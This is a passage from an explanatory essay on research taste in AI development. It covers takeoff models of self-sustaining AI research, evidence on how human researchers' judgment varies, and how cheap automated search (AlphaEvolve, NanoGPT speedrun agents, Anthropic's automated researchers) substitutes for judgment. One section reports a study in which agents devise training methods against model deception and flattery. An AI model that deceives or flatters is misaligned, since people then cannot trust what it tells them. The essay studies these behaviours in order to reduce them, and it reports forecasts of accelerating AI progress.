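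- **The response of capability to efficiency.** They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many AI benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency increases by a factor of *e*, or 2.7.
- **The response of research effort to capability.** This is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index, and they have almost no direct evidence about it.

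A return of 1 means research effort has to rise in proportion to efficiency to keep growth steady. When efficiency increases 2.7 times, the extra 6.5 points of capability must therefore multiply research effort by 2.7. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives a threshold of 0.154, or about 15% more research effort per point.

To see how close current AI comes to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They used the fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's internal survey as the gain between the two models, because earlier estimates for engineers were not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 0.09 per point. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

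Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only one part of research effort. But 0.09 is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may add more per point.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from their estimate of 0.09 to 0.07. Faster growth in research inputs would raise it again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. Comparing 0.154 with 0.09 roughly indicates that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but either number could change enough to alter that conclusion.

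Cunningham and colleagues leave taste for future work, but it could affect this model in two ways. People would remain a bottleneck if AI lacked taste, and further gains in capability would add less and less to research effort, whereas an AI with taste could make research effort grow faster than the model suggests. The model treats better AI mainly as better labor, whose value depends on how much of the research budget goes to running AI researchers. With the values that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the quality of AI labor, that share would have to exceed half of all research spending to reach the threshold, even at the favorable end of the range. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that experimental taste also increases the progress a lab gets from the compute it uses for experiments, which is separate from its effect on labor.

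They do model a related possibility, in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that a lab needs. As in Amdahl's law, making half of the training process almost free would only halve the total cost, and further progress would depend on the other half. They call this a growth spurt and expect it first where checking results takes few resources. For example, AI might make models much cheaper to run before it gets good at designing new architectures. A narrow optimizer could cause such a spurt, but somebody would have to find a new problem for it once the gains stopped.

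### Models that fold taste into research labor

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Kwa presents a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model. It has eight parameters, none of them for research taste. He treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding, and ignores taste at higher levels. Coding and taste might belong to one range of skills, from those used on small tasks to those used on large projects.

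The main variable is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so when AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labor. This speeds up research by much less than tenfold, because labor has diminishing returns and compute also matters. If the exponent on labor were 0.2, automating 90% of tasks would make research 1.6 times as fast, and automating 99% would make it 2.5 times as fast.

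In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Together with growing compute and better software, this automation raises research output to 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035 in most simulations. Kwa concludes that AI could transform research without superhuman taste. But his result doesn't show that AI could do so with no taste at all. Choosing experiments is one of the tasks in AI research, so if it made up more than 1% of the work, AI could not reach 99% automation without doing some of it.

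A taste-only singularity is impossible in this model because AI never does all of the work and taste has no separate effect. METR therefore presents the model as a forecast of when automation will arrive, and says that progress afterwards could be faster if superhuman taste made research much more efficient.

Davidson's work at Forethought, a research organisation, also has no separate measure of taste. He starts with how much algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and compares this with the growth in research effort. He then adjusts upwards because better algorithms also make new capabilities possible. The key number is *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later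 fell to 1.2. Each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before if *r* is 2, and about 0.9 times as long if *r* is 1.2.

Davidson's method counts better ideas as equivalent to more workers. It has the advantage of starting from measured trends in efficiency, but the AI Futures modelers think taste is a more natural unit. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of *r* for *AI 2027* relied on a guess about how long human researchers would need to turn an automated median researcher into one as good as the best. A guess of five years gives an *r* of about 4, and ten years gives about 2.3. For the next and larger step, beyond the best human, the time people would need rises from 19 years to 60.

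### Taste as a by-product of general capability

None of these models separates problem choice from experimental taste. In the AI Futures Model, an AI that designed excellent experiments but chose poor problems would have a single taste multiplier, and the modelers would have to decide how much each ability counted. Such an AI could be very useful to a lab whose leaders already knew which problems mattered, but much less useful to a lab without such leaders.

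The models also explain little about where taste comes from. In the AI Futures Model, effective compute drives both coding and taste. The modelers estimated how quickly taste would improve from how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures, and they built in a correlation between improvements in coding and in taste. Kokotajlo checked the result at the point where AI multiplies coding labor about tenfold. With his parameters, AI at that point has the taste of a median AI company researcher, which sounded about right to him. The original estimates did not use direct measurements of experimental taste, but Jaffe and Sherburn have since made such measurements and used them to recalculate some of these forecasts.

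*AI 2027* also relied on judgment, but it allowed more explicitly for research taste to lag behind coding skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, perhaps because research skills would carry over from coding. They gave a 55% chance that it would need new kinds of training to become one, such as practice at predicting the results of experiments. The remaining 30% was for a deeper scientific obstacle, for example if AI needed to learn from much less data or if nobody could grade research well enough to train on it.

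The argument for a general AI researcher depends on that link. If a lab trained a narrow system on its records of past experiments, the system might choose experiments well without being any better at coding or general reasoning. The lab's taste would improve while its effective compute stayed the same, and the AI Futures Model cannot represent this. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish capabilities that help with AI research from broader ones, and in their equations only the research capabilities need to improve for algorithmic progress to accelerate. They don't estimate how far those capabilities can improve without the broader ones.

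## How much does research taste vary among human researchers?

The most direct estimates for AI research come from asking researchers about their colleagues. The AI Futures Project surveyed 12 people to estimate how much more a top researcher gets out of each chosen experiment than a median researcher does. Their answers led to the 3.7-fold gap in the project's forecasting model.

### A survey of twelve people

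The answers covered two gaps in taste, one from the median researcher to the top and one from the 90th percentile to the top. To see whether taste rises faster near the top, the modelers divided each gap by the number of standard deviations it spans and compared the two slopes. A ratio of 1 between the slopes means that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. The median ratio was 1.01 if the "top researcher" is the best of 1,000 people, and 0.95 if the top researcher is the best of 100. With a ratio of 1, a researcher at the 90th percentile has about 1.7 times the median researcher's taste, and the best of 1,000 has about 2.2 times the taste of the researcher at the 90th percentile.

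The size of the group has a larger effect on the gap itself. If a respondent says the best researcher has 3.7 times the median's taste, and means the best of 1,000 people, each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.53, as in the model. The best of 100 is only about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, so the same answer would imply a factor of 1.75 per standard deviation, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile would have 5.7 times the median's taste. In the model's median case, any ratio above 5.3 is enough for a taste-only singularity, so the forecast could depend on how many colleagues the respondent had in mind.

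Twelve answers also leave a wide margin of error. Even if the sample were random, the 96% confidence interval for the median opinion among all researchers would run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. The modelers advise treating the results with great caution.

A larger survey would still depend on people's impressions, because nobody observes taste directly. Respondents see which colleagues had successful projects. Those colleagues may have chosen better experiments, but they may also have had more chips, stronger engineers or a more patient manager, advantages that early success often brings.

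The earlier eight-person poll by Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to separate taste from everything else. If these components multiply, the median answers of 6.25 times overall and 3.25 times for taste leave a factor of only 1.9 for engineering and other skills. Respondents were asked to make a fine distinction, and judging from other answers, the organisers thought at least two of the eight had confused faster work with faster overall progress.

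Kokotajlo and Lifland also rely on conversations with researchers at AI companies and on differences in pay. One advantage of pay as evidence is that a company loses money if it overestimates someone. But companies also pay for engineering skill, knowledge of how a rival trains its models, and the colleagues a famous researcher might bring along.

All of these comparisons are between people AI companies have already selected. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Multiplied by their 3.25 ratio between a company's best and median researchers, this would give the best researcher roughly 10 to 30 times the taste of the world median. Hiring may also narrow the gap between a company's median and worst researchers. Judging by salaries, they thought this gap was smaller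 than the one between median and best, but they left this out of their forecast.

### Skewed output and multiplied advantages

Studies of scientists in general have much larger samples, though they measure publications and citations instead of taste. *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (Lotka, 1926) counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of people with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 scientists with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. About 60% had published only once.

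Some of those people had probably just left research, so Lotka's law is weak evidence of differences in ability. Early successes can also lead to later ones. Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, argued that well-known scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company might get lucky once, receive a larger share of the compute and have more successes because of it. Output at such a company would be very uneven even if everyone had the same taste.

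Shockley (1957), a co-inventor of the transistor, looked at people working in the same research laboratories. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, he found that some published at least fifty times as fast as others, and that publication rates roughly followed a lognormal distribution. He explained this by treating a paper as the product of eight abilities:

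- thinking of a good problem
- working on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- knowing when to stop and write up
- writing adequately
- learning from criticism
- being determined enough to submit the paper
- making the changes a journal asks for

A researcher who is 50% better than another at all eight abilities produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much, without having to be extraordinary at any one of them. Thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop are arguably research taste. A 50% advantage in these three alone gives 1.5³, or about 3.4, times the output.

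The 50% is only an example, but Shockley's fiftyfold difference allows a rough estimate. If it separates someone near the top of a laboratory from someone equally near the bottom, the person near the top publishes about 7 times as much as the median. If the eight abilities also vary equally and are unrelated, someone who ranks equally high on the three taste abilities combined would be 7^√(3/8), or about 3.3, times better than the median at them. If people who are good at one ability are equally good at the rest, the figure falls to 7^(3/8), or about 2.1. The estimate is higher when the abilities are unrelated because strengths and weaknesses then partly cancel, so each ability has to vary more to produce the same differences in output.

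This calculation still counts every paper as the same amount of progress. Someone who splits one finding into five papers looks five times as productive, and someone who spends three years on an important problem may look idle.

### Whether better researchers have a higher hit rate

If taste varies a lot, one might expect the best researchers to have a larger share of important papers. Simonton (1997), a psychologist who studied creative careers, argued in *Creative Productivity* that they generally do not. His equal-odds rule is:

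*H* = *ρT* + *u*

Here *T* is the number of works someone produces in a period, *H* is the number that become hits, *ρ* is the average hit rate and *u* is random variation. The hit rate does not vary systematically with output, so the scientists with the most hits also tend to have the most forgotten papers. Taken literally, the rule suggests that scientists can get more hits by making more attempts, but not by choosing more carefully.

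But researchers make many choices before they publish a paper. Suppose two researchers each run 120 experiments, and the first needs 20 experiments to get a publishable result while the second needs 10. If one paper in six is a hit, the first publishes 6 papers with 1 hit and the second publishes 12 with 2. Their hit rates are the same, so their publication records would show only that the second was more productive. But the second made twice as much progress with the same number of experiments, which is a taste multiplier of 2.

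Equal odds are therefore evidence mainly against large differences in one part of taste, the ability to tell which publishable projects will turn out to matter. Researchers could still differ greatly in how many experiments they need along the way. Publication records can't show those differences because they leave out most failed experiments.

In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, Sinatra, Wang, Deville and colleagues (2016) looked for stable differences between scientists. They followed 2,887 physicists with long careers and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Physicists had more chances of a hit in periods when they published more.

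Luck could not explain everything, however. Physicists with a very highly cited best paper also tended to have more citations on their other papers. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled the citations of each paper as:

citations = *Q* × *p*

*p* represents a project's luck and is drawn from the same distribution for everyone. *Q* is specific to each researcher and stays roughly constant throughout a career. If a project would get five citations for a physicist with a *Q* of 1, it would get twenty for a physicist with a *Q* of 4.

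In the fitted model, the natural logarithm of *Q* has a variance of about 0.2 and that of *p* about 0.9, so luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variation between papers. A variance of 0.2 still implies that a physicist at the 99.9th percentile has about 4 times the median *Q*, close to the AI Futures Project's 3.7.

*Q* reflects more than taste, though. It also includes clear writing, good collaborators, a prestigious employer and working in an area where people cite one another often. Reputation usually grows during a career while *Q* stays constant, which is some evidence that reputation isn't the main cause of differences in *Q*. But the sample contains only physicists who kept publishing for decades, and impact per paper doesn't account for how many experiments a researcher needs to write each one.

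By the same figures, luck could inflate estimates based on colleagues' track records. If 1,000 researchers were judged by the average of four projects each, the variance due to luck would be 0.9/4, or about 0.225, slightly more than the variance in *Q*. The researcher with the best record would appear about 7.5 times as good as the median, but someone with that record would on average have a *Q* only about 2.6 times the median, with luck accounting for the rest. Judging people on twenty projects would greatly reduce the problem, but few researchers at AI companies have led twenty projects that their colleagues could compare. A respondent who says that the best colleague is 4 times as good may therefore be counting that person's luck as well as their judgment.

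### Predicting results and judging finished work

A more controlled test is to ask experts to predict results before anyone knows them. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) did this in *Predicting Experimental Results*. About 10,000 people recruited online alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, with different kinds of payment and encouragement. DellaVigna and Pope described the experiment to 208 academic experts, gave them the results of three versions and asked them to predict the other fifteen. They also asked students and online workers for predictions.

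The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts' forecasts. Forecasters with more citations, a higher academic rank or more experience of similar experiments were not more accurate. As a group, experts came closer to the actual numbers than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the versions by effectiveness.

Choosing experiments often depends more on ranking them correctly than on predicting the size of each effect. A team with compute for three experiments out of twenty can misjudge every effect size and still pick the right three if it gets the order right. These results suggest that standing in a field is a poor guide to how well someone ranks experiments. They also suggest that averaging the judgments of many ordinary judges can provide some of the value of a good one. Averaging helps when people make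 different mistakes, but it won't correct a mistake that everyone in a lab has learned from the same papers, such as believing that a promising idea is hopeless.

Some people in the study were consistently better forecasters than others. DellaVigna and Pope could identify good forecasters among the non-experts in advance, partly from their accuracy on other versions of the experiment. This suggests that forecasting the results is a real skill, even if it is only loosely related to academic success. But the non-experts may have been helped by the simplicity of the task, since anyone can imagine being bored by pressing two keys. Predicting the effect of a new learning-rate schedule, by contrast, requires technical knowledge most people lack.

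In a second study, *Stability of Experimental Results* (2022), DellaVigna and Pope repeated the experiment with changes to its design and participants. The results held up better across different groups of people than experts had expected. Judging how far a finding will carry over is a large part of interpreting it, and AI researchers make a similar judgment when they guess whether a result from a small model will hold in a large one.

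Technical knowledge does not guarantee good forecasts either. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two AI research ideas would work better. The experts were right about half the time.

Peer review is an easier task for AI researchers than choosing which experiments to run, because the experiments are already finished. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so if both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 35% on average. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

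In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who had organised the experiment, estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. Among accepted papers, scores had no correlation with citations seven years later. Among rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. The reviewers could recognise weak papers but could not predict which good ones would become influential.

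NeurIPS repeated the test in 2021 with many more papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed about 23% of submissions, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again.

Researchers could still differ considerably in taste. If one reviewer in fifty had excellent judgment and the rest were mediocre, committees would still disagree often. But conference organisers would have trouble identifying that reviewer, whose scores would look like one more dissenting opinion until the papers had been cited. The survey of 12 people has the same problem, because respondents had to recognise good taste in others. The experiments are consistent with most competent researchers being able to reject bad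 ideas, and with the valuable differences lying in how they choose among plausible ones.

### When researchers change fields

A person with good taste in one field may not have it in another. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* study of millions of papers and patents, measured what happens when researchers move into new areas. For each paper, the study compared the journals it cited with those the author had cited in earlier work. A paper that cited the same mix of journals had a pivot of 0, and one that cited completely different journals had a pivot of 1.

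About 7% of papers close to the author's previous work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of papers that moved furthest from it. This gap appeared in nearly every field, at every career stage and among highly productive researchers, and it has grown over the past five decades.

People who change fields might do so because their old work was going badly, which would make pivots look more harmful than they are. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at researchers who moved because of outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew scientists from many fields into work on the virus. The penalty was substantial for these researchers too, and it was larger for those who came from more distant fields.

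The fall from 7% to 2% is a factor of more than 3, about as large as the supposed gap in taste between a median and a top AI researcher. The two numbers measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence. Newcomers also lack equipment, collaborators and a reputation in the field, and some choose good problems but make technical mistakes. Even so, such a large drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that taste is mostly a talent that applies in any field.

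It fits better with the view that taste is knowledge people acquire within a particular field. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how research and other kinds of learning work, describes taste as a learned feel for how much information an experiment is likely to give. An experienced AI researcher remembers that a certain kind of improvement usually vanishes in larger models, or that a certain benchmark is noisy, but this knowledge doesn't help much in virology. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention a similar possibility for AI, in which a great engineer and a great scientist plan equally well and notice equally quickly when they are stuck, but the scientist knows and understands more.

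On a rival reading, general ability determines how quickly people acquire this local knowledge. Two physicists who move into biology may both choose poor experiments at first, but three years later one may have excellent taste while the other is still struggling. *You can't skip exploration* distinguishes the quality of a researcher's exploration from their "modelling efficiency", which is how much generalisable insight they get from each observation. Someone with high modelling efficiency would need fewer experiments to develop good taste in a new field. General ability could therefore matter a lot even if researchers' taste is much worse just after they change fields.

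A better test would follow researchers for several years after they changed fields. If general ability matters most, researchers who were outstanding before the move should improve much faster than their new colleagues, including those who started with the same knowledge. If local knowledge matters most, improvement should depend mainly on how many experiments they had run or studied in the new field.

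If the first reading is right, an AI system could learn taste in language-model training from enough records of language-model experiments, without needing to understand biology or law. If the second is right, broad ability would be valuable when records were scarce or the field had just changed.

### A range for the taste multiplier

Most of this evidence is consistent with a gap of about 2 to 6 times between the 99.9th percentile and the median among researchers within one leading AI company. The low end is close to the estimate from Shockley's laboratories if people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. The high end is close to the 6.25-fold gap in Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll, which includes engineering as well as taste. The gap across the whole field could be much wider because companies hire selectively.

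The AI Futures Project's 3.7 and the earlier poll's 3.25 are both near the middle of this range. The physicists' *Q* is similar and comes from a far larger sample, although it measures citations in another field and mixes taste with other advantages. So 3 to 4 is a sensible central guess, but no study has measured how much progress different AI researchers make with the same engineers and experiment compute.

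The remaining uncertainty is large enough to change the forecasts. If the other median values in the AI Futures Model stay the same and improvements in taste are the only source of acceleration, each doubling of AI taste would take about 2.6 times as long as the one before with a gap of 2, and about 5% less time with a gap of 6.

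## How far can cheap massive search replace judgment?

A researcher who can try thousands of ideas does not need to know in advance which one is best, as long as experiments take little compute and successes are easy to recognise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the number of ideas might compensate for a lack of taste, and that AI agents might succeed in directions that an experienced researcher would have abandoned. The main bottleneck would then be evaluating results rather than thinking of ideas.

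### How much compute poor taste costs

Suppose 1% of a researcher's experiments succeed, independently of one another. The chance that *n* experiments all fail is 0.99^*n*, so the researcher needs 69 experiments for a better-than-even chance of at least one success. If a researcher with 3.7 times the taste has a success rate of 3.7%, they need only 19. For a 95% chance, the first researcher needs 299 experiments and the second needs 80.

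So the researcher with ordinary taste has to run about 3.7 times as many experiments. In the AI Futures Model, throughput grows as compute to the power 0.65 when compute is the only limit, so this takes 3.7^(1/0.65), or about 7.5, times the compute. If compute grows threefold a year, as Kwa estimates, that is about 22 months of growth. A search of small, separate trials may be easier to expand than research as a whole, because twice as many chips can run twice as many trials. It would then need closer to 3.7 times the compute.

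Whether massive search is practical depends mostly on the size of each trial. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent in Karpathy's autoresearch program tried about 700 changes to a small model's training script in two days and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% more efficient. At that success rate, about 3%, the agent needed about 24 runs for an even chance of a success. Each run took about five minutes on one chip, so 24 runs took about two hours. If each run had taken a month on a large cluster, 24 runs in a row would have taken two years.

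These sums count all successes as equally valuable and assume that the lab can recognise them. Both assumptions are often wrong.

### Promoting the survivors

A lab can greatly reduce the computing a search needs by dropping weak candidates early. In successive halving, it tests many candidates briefly, drops the worse half, gives the survivors twice as much training and repeats. With 64 candidates and ten minutes each in the first round, every round takes 640 minutes of computing, because each new round runs half as many candidates for twice as long. After six rounds and 64 hours of computing, one candidate is left. Training all 64 for as long as the last two would have taken 341 hours. The method works if early results predict later ones, but it drops any candidate that starts slowly and would have finished well.

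Neural architecture search was an early attempt to automate model design through large-scale search. In work published in 2017, Zoph and Le used 800 chips to train 12,800 candidate networks for one image-recognition task. Two years later, Li and Talwalkar found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as a leading search method on two standard tasks, probably because people had already chosen search spaces in which most networks were reasonable. That left little room for a more sophisticated search method to improve the results. People also designed the transformer, in 2017, without such a search.

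Other searches have found learning algorithms. In 2023, Google researchers evolved programs for updating a model's weights during training, tested the survivors on larger and larger tasks, and arrived at an optimizer called Lion. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used the experience of many game-playing agents to discover a reinforcement-learning rule that beat hand-designed rules on Atari games. In both cases, people chose the building blocks and the training tasks used for scoring.

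### Evolution with a language model

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a language model proposes the changes instead. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically.
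2. The system selects earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system compiles each new program and scores it.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

The database can keep several separate populations, called islands, or it can keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. This stops the search from settling too early on variations of one idea. The language model stays the same during the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, a system that also trains the model on the problem as it searches.

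AlphaEvolve sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%. This shortened training by only about 1%, which is consistent with Amdahl's law because the calculation is a small part of the process. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. These are companies' accounts of their successes, and they don't include the number of problems on which the search found nothing.

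Someone still has to prepare each problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a search that tested about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The search greatly improved on the starting design, but people had to do a lot of work to build a suitable environment and score.

People also have to decide how to spend the search budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each method. On a scheduling task with a tenth of that budget, one method did best with four long runs and another with 36 short ones. On a data-transfer task, the method that was worst with one run was best with 40. Papers in the field often compare methods using one run each, and a lab that chose its method this way could easily choose the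 wrong one.

Better judgment inside the search loop reduces the number of candidates the system has to test. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts a persistent agent in charge of each island and lets it run its own experiments on a program before submitting the next version. On two design tasks, the system reached the final quality of older methods with far fewer evaluations, and produced better programs than an otherwise identical system that could not experiment. The total cost was about the same, however, because the added cost of the experiments offset the savings on evaluations. This kind of judgment would save a lab much more if each evaluation were a long training run.

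### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a long public record of human and AI improvements on one training problem. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, and may change almost anything about the training recipe. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 steps, a 31-fold speed-up.

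In April 2026, METR sorted these records by how non-obvious each idea was. Shallow ideas, such as installing a newer software library, and moderate ones that took some expertise together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas multiplied that speed-up by only about 1.5. This favours search, since most of the measured progress did not need a deep idea. But one of the deep ideas was the optimizer Muon, and the speedrun measures only its effect on a small model. Developers later used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger.

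Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. None of the four was deep, though METR notes that a random sample of recent human records might look much the same. Nobody knows how many failed attempts it took to produce them, or how much direction people gave the AI systems.

In July 2026, METR ran its own agents on the contest to track the costs. It introduced a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would make the same amount of progress. The agent would make more progress on any smaller budget, and the person on any larger one. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up takes roughly 16 hours of human labor, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI system's estimates of the work behind each record.

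Six models started from the March 2026 record, and each had five days and up to $10,000 to spend on computing and AI use. The apparent progress of the older two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. These gains are as large as one or two typical human contributions. The starting program already included some AI-made improvements, which may have left less for the agents to find.

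The result depends heavily on how much human progress costs. Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120 if a 1% speed-up costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if the speed-up costs them $10,000.

The agents' spending shows how search substitutes computing power for judgment. Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The two contestants METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all of theirs. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. They had put in time instead, most of it on ideas that failed. METR thinks a better set-up would have made its agents' experiments cheaper, but would probably not have increased their largest speed-up.

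GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly by adjusting the same few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted about 70% of them. He had more praise for GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by studying how long each training step took.

Newer models do better on a related contest to improve the optimizer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs with 18 models. The baseline score was 3,290 and the human record is 2,600 (lower is better). GPT-5.5 closed 8% of this gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% in a run of nearly nine days. Because the runs started well behind the record, some of the gains may have come from rediscovering what people had already found, whereas METR's agents started close to the best known program.

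### Shallow and deep improvements

If an agent can do a few days of human work for less money, running it twice might be expected to do twice as much. Cunningham and Shetty explain why it may not. In their model, research is like picking apples from a tree. People can reach any apple, while a robot picks faster but reaches only the lower branches. A shallow improvement is one that the agent can find, and a deep improvement is one that it can't. The share of apples left on the tree is:

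*λ* e^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − *λ*) e^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

*λ* is the share of apples within the robot's reach. *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which they find apples. Both people and agents reduce the first term, which represents the apples on the lower branches, but only people reduce the second.

Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the improvements and finds them five times as fast per dollar as people do (*r*_H = 0.5, *r*_A = 2.5). If the lab spends one unit of money on either the agent or people, the agent finds 55% of all improvements and people find 39%. With two units, the agent finds 60% and people find 63%. They find equal shares at the expenditure horizon, about 1.8 units. If the lab can divide the two units, it does best by spending about 0.7 on the agent and 1.3 on people, who together find 74%.

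A better agent can find improvements that earlier agents couldn't, so each new generation of models would bring a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. People would still matter for deep improvements but would no longer need to spend time on shallow ones. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that as of March 2026 an agent's contribution to an optimization problem was worth between a week and a month of professional work. METR's best horizon in July was worth only 22 hours at the same wage, though on a program that earlier agents had already improved.

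The model leaves out that a deep idea can create new, easy improvements for search to find. In November 2024, a NanoGPT contestant borrowed a pattern of connections from image-processing networks, and later records kept building on it. A lab that relied only on search might therefore run out of such improvements when a single good idea would have supplied more.

The boundary is also less sharp than in the model. METR found that the newer agents kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of the budget adding a similar gain. Returns diminished steeply, but there was no clear point at which the gains stopped.

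### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The NanoGPT contestants had been improving their program for almost two years before METR's agents started. Search does much better on problems where people have made less progress. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than the weaker one and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

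Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. A researcher with limited compute would probably have skipped those directions, so taste could have made this search worse.

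People supplied a little judgment by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score based on three to five public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

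For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

There were about four human ideas per problem against roughly 150 scored methods from the agents, and the researchers had a single attempt, with no chance to revise an idea after seeing how it did. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that search can beat experienced people's first guesses at low cost, since an hour of an agent's work cost about $4 and an hour of a researcher's cost $150. The study didn't test how the researchers would have done with even ten attempts each.

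A second test comes closer to measuring the value of taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The scores were similar. If a lack of good starting ideas were holding the agents back, the researchers' ideas should have helped. But the agents were free to abandon those ideas, and the researchers may not have been among the best in the field.

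Trying many methods worked for the agents partly because earlier researchers had already found a good place to search. On the flattery problem, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on that problem, the share of the safety gap that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%, although they tried this only once.

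### Where more search stops helping

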